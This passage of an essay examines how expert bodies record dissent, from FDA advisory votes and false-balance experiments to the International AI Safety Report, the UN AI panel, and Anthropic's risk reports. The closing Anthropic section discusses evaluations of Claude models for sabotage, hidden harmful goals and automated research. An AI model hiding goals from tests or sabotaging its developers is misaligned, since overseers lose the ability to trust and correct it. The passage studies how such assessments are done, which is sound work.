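The size of a split also depends on how the committee votes. Until 2007, members of FDA committees voted one after another and explained their votes as they went, so later voters knew what earlier ones had said. The FDA then had everyone vote at once. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, a study of 563 meetings from 1999 to 2016, reports that unanimous votes fell from around 45% of the questions to 26%. The drugs had not become harder to judge, so some of the earlier unanimity must have come from the voting procedure.

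The FDA had made the change because it feared that members were following each other's votes. The study found that after the change, members also asked each other more questions, shared the speaking time more equally and covered a wider range of topics. When the researchers accounted for this wider range, the effect of the voting method on unanimity fell by more than half and was no longer statistically significant, so members seem to have disagreed more partly because they had heard more topics discussed. Fewer of the drugs they recommended were later withdrawn or given the most serious kind of warning, which suggests that the advice improved. However, Congress also limited advisers' conflicts of interest in 2007, which could have helped.

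This change made unanimous votes rarer for a reason unrelated to the drugs, so it could help separate the effect of dissent from the effect of a drug being hard to judge. If unanimity itself makes the agency more likely to follow a committee's advice, the agency should have followed its committees less often after 2007. This test would still be imperfect, because better discussion could have made the split recommendations more persuasive.

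Two FDA advisory votes in 2026 show how little a vote count can reveal about the evidence. In April the FDA's cancer advisers voted 6 to 3 against camizestrant, a breast cancer drug. In *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial*, McKenzie interviewed Harpreet Singh, a former FDA division director who attended without a vote and would have voted yes. Singh said the members kept returning to the lack of a survival benefit, although the company had not designed the trial to detect one. If that was the main reason for the six votes, they deserve less weight than their number suggests. Fidler (2026), in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*, reports that in July another panel narrowly endorsed broader use of four peptides, which are short chains of amino acids, despite little substantive evidence that they were safe or effective.

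In Chaudhry and colleagues' data, half of the voters were temporary members, whom the FDA adds for their knowledge of the drug or disease under review. In 18 meetings, the agency's action matched the advice of only one of the two groups. It matched the temporary members 12 times and the permanent members 6 times. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in four, so this is only weak evidence that the FDA gives the temporary members' advice more weight.

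### A count beside two opinions

Experiments can avoid the problem of hard cases because the researcher decides who sees a dissent. Aklin and Urpelainen (2014), in *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, varied the level of scientific certainty in a survey on environmental policy. Even modest dissent lowered support, which is the finding Dang cites, and the effect did not depend on respondents' socioeconomic background. People may overreact to a few dissenters, or they may sensibly become more cautious when scientists are less sure. The survey cannot show which is true, because there is no correct amount by which support should fall.

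Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion*, set tasks with better-defined answers. In three studies, Americans recruited online estimated the overall review scores of ten unnamed films, five that had impressed nearly all the critics and five that had divided them. Everyone saw how many critics had given each film a positive, mixed or negative review. Some also saw an excerpt from the most positive review and one from the most negative, labelled as such.

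After excluding inattentive participants, Koehler had about 90 people in each group. Those who read the opposing excerpts distinguished the two sets of films less sharply, with effects of 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 standard deviations. At 0.29, a randomly chosen person who saw only the counts would distinguish the films better than one who also saw the excerpts about 58% of the time, and at 0.59 about 66% of the time. The largest effect came in the study that made people rate each excerpt first, so readers of a real report who skim the numbers and remember the quotations might be affected more, though Koehler did not test this.

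A fourth study used real votes from a panel of economists. Each of its 402 participants saw one statement with its percentages from the table below. Some also saw a short comment from an economist on each side. The last column gives the approximate chance that two randomly chosen economists would share a view, calculated by adding the squares of the three shares.

| Statement | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree | Two share a view |
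|---|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel economy rules | 93% | 5% | 2% | 87% |
| Letting taxis raise prices at busy times benefits consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% | 75% |
| Automation is a central reason for stagnant US wages | 40% | 35% | 24% | 34% |
| A higher minimum wage makes it harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% | 35% |

Koehler asked participants to rate the economists' agreement, to estimate the chance in the last column, and to predict how many of 20 further economists would agree. On a combined measure, people who had read the comments saw less difference between the agreed statements and the disputed ones. Almost all of this reduction came from the agreed statements, where a comment from the 2% or 4% in the minority had received as much space as one from the majority. The effect accounted for about 3% of the variation in the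 answers that other factors did not explain. It was statistically significant for the first two questions but not for the prediction about 20 economists.

This is a mild form of false balance, since the true count was on the same screen. Koehler considered several explanations. People may fail to discount a comment that someone selected because it was unusual. Two opposing comments may also make them think in terms of two equal sides, or leave them less confident. The studies were not designed to decide between these explanations, but which one is right matters for how reports are designed. If readers are thinking in terms of two sides, a panel could print comments in proportion to how many members hold each view.

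Koehler also asked participants whether the experts agreed enough to guide government policy. Again, those who had read the comments distinguished less between the agreed and disputed statements. This is harder to call a mistake, because the dissenting comment on the carbon tax argued that no sufficient tax was feasible worldwide, and a reader might reasonably find that relevant to policy even if only one economist in fifty said it. The experiments show that quoting a dissent makes experts look more divided than they are, but not that it makes readers judge the evidence less accurately, because a count of experts doesn't measure the strength of the evidence.

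The fourth study also comes closest to testing placement. Koehler varied whether the percentages appeared above or below the comments, and found no significant effect. He also varied which comment came first. People were more likely to think there was enough agreement for policy when the economist who agreed with the statement came first, with an average rating of 3.25 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.87 when that economist came second. That was the only significant result among ten comparisons of order, so it needs to be replicated. All of the text was also on a single screen, unlike a report with its dissent on page 180.

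### Can a sentence about the evidence repair the damage?

As a remedy, journalism scholars have proposed weight-of-evidence reporting, in which the writer includes both views but also says where most of the evidence and expert opinion lies. Studies before Koehler's found that such statements reduce the distortion, but Koehler's results suggest that even exact figures leave some of it. In experiments on the discredited link between vaccines and autism, Graham Dixon and colleagues found that figures worked better when shown with a photograph of one or more scientists from the majority. Katherine Kortenkamp and Bianca Basten found that a vague label, identifying an expert as one of the few who disagree, was not a complete remedy.

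A study described in Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting* similarly found that readers gave less weight to people who deny climate change after seeing a statement emphasising the expert consensus. Without that statement, the contrarian view influenced readers no matter who expressed it. This supports printing the size and standing of a panel's minority next to its argument, in equally plain words.

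However, correcting readers' idea of the consensus may not change what they want done. *The "Gateway Belief" illusion*, a critical reanalysis of a well-known experiment on climate messages, lists several studies in which such messages failed. In one, by Toby Bolsen and James Druckman, the messages had no effect on support for policies to limit climate change, and they backfired among politically sophisticated Republicans. The reanalysis is not meant as a full review of the research, so its list is not a fair sample. But these results do not fit easily with those of Aklin and Urpelainen. Perhaps news of a dissent lowers support more easily than news of a consensus raises it. Or many Americans may already have made up their minds about climate change, whereas few of Koehler's participants probably had strong feelings about taxi prices.

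### Conflicting experts and vague ones

A planner could end up with the same range whether two scientists both say the sea will rise by between 40 and 80 cm, or one says 40 cm and the other says 80 cm. In experiments published in 1999, the psychologist Michael Smithson found that people generally preferred sources who agreed on a vague account to sources who gave precise but conflicting ones. They also tended to trust the conflicting sources less. He called this conflict aversion.

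A panel that wants readers to trust it therefore has an incentive to turn a disagreement into a broad range that all its members can sign, as the dam inspectors did with the word "probably". If one scientist gets 40 cm because her model leaves out a process that the other scientist's model includes, a planner who sees only the common range won't know this.

Smithson's participants may have been reasoning rationally. When two experts contradict each other, at least one is wrong, while two who give the same wide range may both be right. In a report, though, the panel chooses how to describe its members' views, and describing them with a wide range does not make any member more reliable.

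### Dissent among the people who decide

Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) ran an influential experiment that people sometimes cite as evidence for printing dissents. In it, 135 groups of three chose among four job candidates. Each member received only some of the information, and the group could identify the best candidate only by pooling it. Groups whose members all preferred the same wrong candidate beforehand hardly ever found the best one. Groups that disagreed did better, even if nobody had started with the right answer, and better still if somebody had. They did better mainly because they discussed the candidates more intensively.

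This resembles what happened at the FDA after 2007, and it is a good argument for recruiting people who disagree and making them talk. But it concerns how dissent affects a group before it decides. Members of the group can question the dissenter and offer missing facts, but a minister reading the finished report cannot. A panel could also reach a better answer by arguing well and print no dissent, or print a dissent that nobody had discussed. An experiment on readers therefore has to hold the panel's work constant and change only the report.

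### From online volunteers to officials

Koehler's participants earned 25 cents each for a task that, in the film studies, took about five minutes. Officials have more at stake and more help. Colin Powell's aides could explain the laboratory tests of the aluminium tubes to him, and the FDA employs people who can reanalyse a trial. Two quotations of equal length should be less likely to mislead such readers. But most senators voted on Iraq without reading the full estimate, and a busy official who skims a summary may read more like Koehler's participants than like the FDA's analysts.

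The main problem in offices is that officials may never reach a dissent in a long document, or may have forgotten it three months later, as Stephen Hadley forgot the CIA's warnings about uranium. The experiments excluded this problem. Everybody in the balance group had the dissent in front of them, and Koehler asked questions to make sure they had read it. The effect was measured a minute after reading, so the experiments provide little evidence about officials who miss a dissent or forget it.

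Officials often have a policy to defend as well. Koehler deliberately chose questions on which people were unlikely to hold strong views, and he noted that people with strong views might find it easier to dismiss an expert they disagree with. Such readers might also give too much weight to a weak dissent that suits them. So his estimates could be too high for an official who dislikes the dissent and too low for one who welcomes it.

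### An experiment on placement

None of these experiments compared the same dissent in a footnote, an appendix and the main text. A study could do so using a realistic report on a dam, long enough that the appendix is far from the summary. Each reader would receive one version at random and have half an hour to decide whether to pay for a larger spillway. The dissent would have the same wording in every version, since an appendix has room for better reasons, and those might affect readers' decisions regardless of placement.

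The dissent should also come in a strong version, in which the hydrologists have dated the silt at several sites by two methods, and a weak one, in which they have a single site and doubtful dates. A prominent dissent will probably influence more readers, but that is an improvement only if they respond much more to the strong evidence than to the weak. The best placement is the one that makes this difference largest. Afterwards the researchers would ask each reader whether anyone on the panel had disagreed, how likely the spillway was to be too small, and what the reader had decided. They would repeat the first question three months later.

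Such an experiment needs a lot of readers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% level of significance, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d².

For d = 0.3, close to Koehler's smaller effects, each group needs about 175 people. Testing whether placement changes the gap between strong and weak dissents takes twice as many in each group, because it compares two differences. Two placements and two strengths would need about 1,400 people, and all six placements in the dam example would need about 4,200. There are enough online volunteers for studies of this size, but not enough officials. Researchers could reduce the number of officials needed by asking each one to read several short reports on different subjects, with the placements and strengths mixed.

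A body that issues many reports could also run a simpler version with its actual readers. It would prepare two layouts of the same report, one with the dissent in the summary and one with it in the appendix, and send each legislator's office one of them at random. A week later, it would ask each office what the panel had concluded and whether anyone had disagreed. Both groups would have received the same information, and the body would learn from their answers whether offices had read the appendix.

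## The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is a series of scientific assessments of general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The project began at the UK government's summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. An interim report came out in May 2024, followed by full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. Governments are free to ignore the report, just as the FDA is free to ignore its advisers. Unlike those advisers, the contributors don't vote, so readers can learn how divided they were only from what the contributors chose to publish.

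### Who writes and who decides

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the University of Montreal, chaired all three editions. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a set of procedures from February of that year, sets out the rules for the first two. The chair appoints the writers and the senior advisers who guide them, sets the scope, and has the final say on the wording. An Expert Advisory Panel, made up of nominees of the governments that attended the summit and one from the United Nations, comments on drafts.

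When panel members disagree about the text, the chair and the secretariat first try to bring them to consensus. If that fails, the chair decides. Members then see a near-final version, and anyone who still disagrees can have their view noted in the report "as footnotes or at an appendix".

A government's nominee can't block a sentence, whereas governments on the UN climate panel approve their summaries line by line. Without vetoes, the text isn't weakened to satisfy everyone, but readers depend heavily on the judgement of one scientist, Yoshua Bengio. He has warned publicly about grave dangers from AI, so panel members who think him too pessimistic have good reason to want their objections in print.

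The right to a note is more limited than the National Academies' rule on dissents. The procedures don't require the dissenter to give evidence, the chair to reply, or the summary to mention the note. They also give this right only to the advisory panel. The interim report, by Bengio, Mindermann, Privitera and colleagues (2024), *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, lists 32 panel members, 16 writers and 26 senior advisers. The advisers included Stuart Russell, who has long warned that people could lose control of advanced AI, and Arvind Narayanan, who is known for criticising exaggerated claims about it. They could argue with the writers over a sentence but had no right to a note.

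The report also carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or the governments that supported it.

### Disagreement in the panel and in the field

The procedures treat disagreement among AI researchers in general separately from panel members' objections to the report. The main text should state clearly where experts agree, acknowledge "where and why" they disagree, and present the debate objectively. For example, if some researchers think AI progress is about to stall, the chapter on progress should describe their view, but a panel member's objection that the chapter gives those researchers too little space would go in a note.

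The interim report's chapter on fairness handles a dispute in the field quite well, because it shows readers what each side claims and what kind of evidence bears on it. Some researchers think an AI system cannot satisfy several definitions of fairness at once, or become fairer without losing accuracy. The chapter gives the counter-argument that practical solutions exist despite the theoretical limits, and cites experiments in which such trade-offs could often be resolved. It then warns that no existing method removes all bias.

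Bengio and colleagues tell readers much less about their own disagreements. They write in both the summary and the conclusion that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", but they don't list the questions there or say how many contributors took each side. The geneticists of 1956 also acknowledged that they differed without saying by how much.

### The "Differing views" page

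The interim report has a page headed "Differing views" (page 86), between a note from the chair and the glossary. Both entries paraphrase one panel member, Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, in the third person.

In the first entry, Seoighe objects that the report's general tone is "excessively negative". He accepts that the report describes the future of AI as open, but thinks its language could leave the impression that humanity's outlook is bleak whatever anyone does, and that this could weaken the report's influence on policymakers.

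In the second entry, Seoighe asked that future editions assess how generative AI affects education, democratic processes and the supply of information, and that they consider regulation alongside technical remedies. He also wanted them to cover human rights assessments, which developers could carry out before they build or release a system. He called their absence a significant omission.

Neither entry disputes a finding, so neither gives readers a reason to change their estimate of any risk. Seoighe could be right about the tone even if every sentence in the report is accurate. However, his complaint is a prediction about how policymakers will react, and the note contains no evidence for it.

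The report does not answer him directly, but a reader can piece together a partial answer from the rest of it. It describes very positive outcomes as possible and states that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable. It also states that it does not aim to cover every effect on society, though it has sections on disinformation and privacy. In his note on the next edition, Bengio promises more on the environment and on unequal access to AI, but does not mention human rights assessments. The procedures bar policy recommendations, which may have made the writers wary of discussing regulation, though they could have described several kinds of regulation without recommending one.

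The contents lists of the 2025 and 2026 editions have no "Differing views" section, but this is poor evidence that everyone agreed. The procedures covered the 2025 edition too, so its panel members had the same right to a note. A footnote would not appear in a contents list. Some members may have won changes to the draft, and others may have decided a note wasn't worth the trouble. The UK government was due to review the rules before any later report, so the 2026 panel may have worked under different ones.

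### How three editions describe the pace of progress

The pace of AI progress affects almost every risk in the report, because faster progress leaves governments less time to prepare. The editions' summaries word the disagreement about this pace differently.

| Edition | Views on future progress | What readers learn about the support for each |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Some experts think a slowdown is by far the most likely. Others think extremely rapid progress is possible or likely. | No count of experts and no comparison of the evidence |
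| January 2025 | Experts variously think that slow, rapid or extremely rapid progress is possible. | No count, but the chair adds a signed note about new test results |
| February 2026 | By 2030, progress could plausibly slow or level off, continue at its current rate, or speed up sharply. | A possible cause for each path, but no probabilities |

The two camps of 2024 may not disagree. An expert who gives a slowdown a 70% chance and extremely rapid progress a 10% chance belongs in both, because she thinks a slowdown is by far the most likely outcome and that extremely rapid progress is possible. A reader would need each camp's probabilities, or at least its size, to know whether the experts disagreed much.

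The chapter that the 2024 summary draws on is more useful because it divides the question of how quickly AI will advance into three parts: whether developers will keep rapidly increasing the computing power and data they use, whether doing so would bring rapid advances, and whether better algorithms would. Experts who agree on the first part can still disagree on the second. Bengio wanted the next edition to be more explicit, in some cases, about how compelling particular studies were.

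The 2025 edition left the positions almost unchanged, but Bengio's note gave readers a reason to lean towards one of them. After the writers had finished, OpenAI announced early results for its model o3, which did far better than earlier models on several difficult tests. Bengio wrote that one of these results was a breakthrough that many experts, including him, had until recently thought out of reach. He took the results as a sign that progress might stay fast or even accelerate. Adding a note was a good way to include late evidence without rewriting a text others had worked on, and because Bengio signed it, readers knew whose judgement it was, but no expert who expected a slowdown had a matching note.

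In 2026 the summary switched from describing what experts believe to describing what could happen. It says progress might slow because of shortages of data or energy, or accelerate because AI systems speed up AI research. This is an improvement in that readers can watch for those causes, but they can no longer tell whether the experts are divided or share the same uncertainty. Michael Smithson's experiments on conflicting and vague experts suggest that readers are likely to trust a wide range that all the experts accept more than an open conflict, even if the underlying views haven't changed.

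Later measurements count against a slowdown so far. A graph in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) shows that an index of AI capabilities from Epoch AI, a research institute, rose by 8.1 points a year before April 2024 and 15.3 points a year afterwards. The same graph shows that the length of software tasks AI systems can complete, as measured by the research organisation METR, doubled every 6.6 months at first and every 4.6 months after October 2024. Nobody can score the 2024 experts' predictions, because the summary did not say when the slowdown would come or how to measure it. If it had, the next edition could have given more weight to whichever group had predicted better.

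### Reactions from governments and critics

The UK government said the interim report highlighted areas of "uncertainty, consensus or dissent". This fairly describes how the report treats debates in the field, but it is less true of disagreement within its own panel. The panel's one dissenter appears near the back of the report and not in the summary's highlights.

Computer Weekly quoted Marietje Schaake of Stanford University as saying the report "catalyses expert views" on AI's development and risks. She was one of the report's senior advisers, so her praise is not an outside assessment. Computer Weekly also reported that the next edition would take evidence from industry and civil society. Bengio had kept companies out of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest, although he acknowledged that they were responsible for most of the recent advances. Company contributors would have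 direct knowledge of the newest systems, but also a commercial interest in how the report described the risks.

The United States had a nominee on the 2024 panel, Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce, but was absent from the 2026 edition. An absence is harder to interpret than a dissent. Seoighe stated in his note what he objected to, but a government may be absent because it rejects a finding, distrusts the whole exercise, or wants to avoid any association with rules that other countries might base on it. Without a stated objection to the science, the American absence is no reason to think any finding less likely to be true. It may still matter a great deal for what happens next, because companies in the United States develop many of the leading models.

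### Proposals for a UN panel

In August 2024, while the first edition was still in preparation, the Carnegie Endowment suggested two separate processes for assessing AI. The UN would produce broad reports every few years with deep involvement from governments, similar to those of the climate panel, and another international body would report each year on the risks of advanced AI. Carnegie warned that a purely scientific process under the UN might dilute the material on risks without gaining the legitimacy that comes from involving governments.

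The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed letting an Advisory Council add footnotes with dissenting opinions to the final report. The council would aim for consensus but could approve the report, or change its wording, by a two-thirds majority. On a council of 30, up to ten members could be outvoted on a sentence, so the footnotes would matter more than in a body that requires unanimity. But since the council's power to amend was meant to secure political support, some footnotes might record political objections to sound scientific findings.

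In August 2025 the UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose design is closer to the one Carnegie had warned against. In February 2026 it appointed 40 experts, from more than 2,600 applicants, to serve in a personal capacity. The members elected Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. The United Nations' *FAQ* says the panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval. It does not mention a vote, a right to dissent or any rule for settling disagreements.

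### The UN panel's first report

The panel's mandate includes documenting disagreements as well as consensus. It published its first report on 1 July 2026, just under four months after its first meeting. According to a disclaimer, the content represents "a broad consensus among its members", and no member has to endorse every point. The panel then describes the agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "unanimous". The report has no section for members' dissents.

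Ressa told reporters that the panel had required broad scientific consensus before it included a finding, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). She presented this as caution, and it does protect readers from claims that only a few members believe. But a well-supported minority finding could also be left out with no record of it. The 2024 procedures for the Safety Report at least gave outvoted panel members a place to record such a finding.

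Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, criticised the UN panel for smoothing over disagreements among its members. They expected 40 experts from different disciplines and regions to disagree, and saw nothing wrong with that. They asked the panel to publish what counts as a consensus and how it handles minority positions, to set out competing views with the basis for each, and to use graded language for the strength of the evidence. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so she is not hostile to the idea of one.

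Their criticism is right about the panel's members but too broad about the field. The panel reports that young American workers in jobs exposed to AI have lost ground, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment or wages. It also lists questions on which it can't yet draw confident conclusions. It is particularly frank about economic forecasts. Cautious estimates put AI's contribution to total factor productivity, a measure of how efficiently an economy uses its labour and capital, below 1% over ten years. Other estimates put output 5 to 7% higher, and in one scenario of full automation it rises roughly tenfold.

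The panel tries to explain that disagreement using a large survey of economists, AI researchers and forecasters. It reports in a footnote that most of the disagreement remains even when respondents consider the same scenario for AI progress, so they differ mainly over how labour markets will absorb AI. That is more useful to a finance minister than knowing only that forecasts vary. However, the panel is unclear about the survey's main figure. In the text, it gives 1.2% a year as AI's contribution to US productivity growth, but in the footnote it describes the same 1.2% as total productivity growth, which would include growth from other causes.

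The United Nations panel is less even-handed than the Safety Report about the pace of progress. The panel states that improvement "has not slowed down and is potentially accelerating", which its graph supports. It then outlines a path to self-improving AI agents and "exponential acceleration of the technology" in the long term. It mentions shortages of energy and good data as obstacles, but it gives no probabilities and does not describe any experts who think those shortages will bring a lasting slowdown. Readers need that opposing view more for the long term, because recent measurements are good evidence about recent progress but much weaker evidence about the distant future.

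Tucker and colleagues also object that the panel warns about developers assessing their own systems but relies heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them. The panel requires members to disclose conflicts of interest, but the report does not include their declarations. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. Four out of 40 members could not have dictated the text, but without a record of who argued for what, outsiders can't tell whether those four influenced the parts that concern their employers.

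The UN panel covered most of what Seoighe had found missing in 2024. Its report discusses education, democracy and the information people rely on, and recommends human rights assessments throughout the life of an AI system. His note probably had little influence on this, because the UN panel has a broader mandate and its own members. A dissent about scope, like his, can be easier to satisfy than one about tone, because another body can cover the missing topics.

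The UN panel's next annual report is due in May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report* page, which gives the panel time to adopt rules on dissent. Even if it does, agreement between the two assessments may not be independent confirmation. Bengio has led both. Balaraman Ravindran, Hoda Heidari and Teresa Ludermir sit on the UN panel and also worked on the interim Safety Report, Ravindran as an adviser nominated by India, Heidari as a writer and Ludermir as a senior adviser. The UN panel also cites the 2026 Safety Report repeatedly, including for the finding that capabilities continue to improve.

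## Anthropic: staff surveys and reviews of risk findings

The members of the UN panel don't work for the governments they advise. At an AI company, the people who know most about a new model are employees, and their superiors read their findings and decide whether to release the model. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has asked its own researchers whether a model could replace a junior colleague. It has also let an outside organisation criticise its reports on catastrophic risk.

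### Who decides, and what happens to an objection

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is a frontier safety framework, which is an AI developer's written rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. Version 3.4 (2026) took effect on 8 July. Every three to six months, the company must publish a Risk Report in which it assesses the dangers of its models and explains whether the benefits justify them. Staff with the relevant expertise write the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then "make the ultimate determination regarding the adequacy of the risk assessment". They also decide on any development or release plans that depend on the assessment.

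| Question about an objection from staff | Rule in version 3.4 |
|---|---|
| Must the company ask for objections? | Yes. It will "solicit comprehensive internal feedback" on the report, looking for weak methods and gaps in the analysis. |
| Must somebody write them down? | No explicit rule, but the feedback goes to the chief executive and the officer with the report. |
| Must the company answer them? | No rule. |
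| Do they reach the board? | Yes, with the rest of the feedback, after the two executives have approved the report. |
| Must the company publish them? | No rule. |

Anthropic doesn't guarantee that it will publish dissenting views, whereas the National Academies entitle a dissenter to an appendix. Dissent at Anthropic does reach influential readers, including the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of the company's directors. Normally the board and the trust receive the feedback too late to affect the decision. They have to approve a report only if the company justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to the risk from other developers. Even then, the policy doesn't require that they see the feedback before approving the report.

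The policy sets out this procedure only for Risk Reports. If Anthropic releases a much more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate risk analysis, but no rule requires it to collect staff feedback on that analysis.

An employee who thinks the company has broken the policy has a stronger procedure. She can report the breach anonymously to the officer or to an executive who does not work under the officer. The company must investigate, document what it finds, protect her from retaliation and brief the board every quarter, including on reports it could not substantiate. If it confirms a breach involving a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly and "may" tell the public. Anthropic (2026) also gave staff a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

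But an employee who thinks the company followed every rule and still reached the wrong conclusion has no breach to report. Most scientific disagreements are of this kind, and the policy treats them as feedback.

### Sixteen employees and Claude Opus 4.6

Before Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, one of its thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. If a model crossed that threshold, the company had to identify the main risks of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own and explain how the company had reduced them. By the time of Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, models had reached the top of the scale on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to judge whether the model had crossed the threshold.

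The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Eleven people thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic then directly messaged the five whose answers implied more risk. It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

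The account of the result differed between documents. Among the Anthropic documents in the table, only the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, the company's report on the model's tests and safety findings, includes the original answers.

| Document | What it gives as the result |
|---|---|
| System card, February 2026 | Three said "likely" and two "already possible", before the follow-up |
| Sabotage risk report, February 2026 | "0 of 16" believed the model could become such a replacement |
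| Risk Report, February 2026 | "None of the participants" believed the model met the threshold |
| METR's review, May 2026 | Fifteen put the chance below 50% after the follow-up, and one never answered directly |

According to the research organisation METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in private correspondence that one of the five respondents had never said the model fell short of the threshold. Anthropic had counted this person as a "no" because the respondent "was clearly answering something different". METR (2026) called this a miscount and rated it a significant issue. Two months earlier, METR had written that all five had changed their answers, missing the exception despite its private access.

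The answer options were a bigger problem than the count. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had privately put the chance at 40%, the company could still have reported that none of them believed it. A developer would want to take precautions against a dangerous capability well before its probability reached 50%, just as the reader in the dam example paid for a spillway she probably didn't need.

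The sample was also small. Even if the 16 staff had been chosen at random and none had dissented, about 17% of their colleagues could have held the opposite view, because a random sample of 16 would miss a minority that size one time in twenty. METR also doubts that people can judge such questions well. Its randomised trials of how AI tools affect programmers' productivity have made it sceptical of what people say in surveys about AI's effect on their own work.

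Anthropic wrote in February that ruling out the threshold was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It had therefore promised to write a sabotage risk report for every frontier model clearly more capable than the previous one, Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. The company would have had to write much the same kind of document if it had accepted the five employees' first answers. Unfortunately, the company then used the survey in the sabotage report as its main evidence that Opus 4.6 had limited abilities, so the extra precaution depended on the same 16 people whose answers had seemed too subjective to rely on alone.

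The current policy has a different threshold, which a model crosses if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include the automation of research. A similar survey would be less useful now, because a researcher can judge whether a model could do a junior colleague's job, but few can judge the speed of the whole field.

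In July the company added that the threshold isn't crossed if AI tools only offset a slowdown elsewhere and keep progress steady, arguing that the steady trend might well continue in that case. An employee who thinks AI has greatly accelerated her work can therefore agree that the model is below the threshold. A new definition can thus remove a disagreement from the record even if nobody has changed their mind about the model.

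### What a second conversation can change

Anthropic had good reason to ask the five what they meant, because they might simply have read a term differently, as some members of the earthquake panels did. Pressing someone can also reveal a disagreement, as when Feynman got a NASA manager to put a number on the risk of engine failure. But Feynman wanted to know how much the manager and his engineers disagreed, whereas Anthropic was questioning people whose answers counted against its conclusion.

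Anthropic questioned people on only one side. A hypothetical example shows the effect. At a company with 100 employees, 20 think a model has crossed a threshold and 80 think it hasn't. One in ten of each group misreads the question and ticks the wrong box, so the company receives 26 "yes" answers, 18 sincere and eight mistaken. It questions only those 26 people and corrects the eight mistakes, leaving 18. That is much closer to the true figure of 20 than 26 was, but the company never finds the two people who ticked "no" by mistake.

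Now suppose that a third of the 18 sincere dissenters back down when a colleague asks them to explain themselves, so the count falls to 12. In the company's records, the six who backed down look the same as the eight who had misread the question. In this example, pressure distorts the result three times as much as one-sided checking does, and the company can't measure the effect of pressure from the final answers.

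The survey's wording may have added to the pressure. Its title included "ASL 4", Anthropic's name for a stricter set of safeguards, and staff read at the start that their answers would be a main input into deciding whether the model needed those safeguards. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", so employees knew which answer the company expected before they gave their own.

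METR first wrote that it was very uncertain how much the follow-up had influenced the five. After Anthropic shared summaries of the conversations, METR saw no reason to think the pressure had been strong and rated the problem as minor. But METR had not read the conversations themselves, and a summary by the person who asked the questions is not the best evidence of whether there was pressure.

For future surveys, METR recommended more participants, neutral wording, and either an answer option such as "below 1%" or a box for entering any percentage. It also asked Anthropic to report how long participants had used the model and what access they had. Questioning all 16 participants about their answers would have caught mistakes in both directions without singling anyone out. If Anthropic had printed the first answers beside the final ones in all three documents, readers could have decided how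 much weight to give the five changes of mind.

### What the reviewers disputed

In October 2025, Anthropic tried a more open way of handling criticism by publishing two reviews of a risk report alongside the report itself. The pilot report (Anthropic, 2025) covered sabotage by Claude Opus 4, meaning harmful actions the model might take on its own that could contribute to a later catastrophe. The company judged the risk very low but not negligible. METR wrote one review and Anthropic's internal Alignment Stress-Testing team wrote the other. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Sam Bowman of Anthropic explains that the internal team had access to all the same information, checked the facts and reanalysed many of the results. Its members disagreed with some of the framing but agreed with the conclusion.

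Anthropic replied that the report's main authors largely agreed with the reviews but did not endorse every concern. It listed some possible improvements in an appendix. The authors thought more discussion could have settled some of the disagreements, but they preferred to publish without waiting for consensus. The geneticists of 1956, by contrast, did not disclose how much they disagreed. Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold, so Anthropic's policy did not require the report, which made openness easier in this case.

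METR's 2026 reviews are more informative than a simple statement of agreement. For each of the company's main claims, METR assessed whether the company had explained its evidence clearly and whether its reasoning supported the claim, then said whether it agreed. The table shows METR's verdicts on agreement and reasoning for five of the claims.

| Anthropic's claim about Opus 4.6 | Does METR agree? | METR's grade for the reasoning |
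|---|---|---|
| The risk of catastrophe from its misaligned actions is very low but not negligible | Yes | Significant issues |
| It is very unlikely to be able to hide harmful goals from Anthropic's tests | Uncertain | Significant issues |
| It is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Yes | Significant issues |
| This is enough to consider the risk from automated research low for now | Uncertain | Significant issues |
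| The risk of catastrophe from automated research is very low | Yes | Significant issues |

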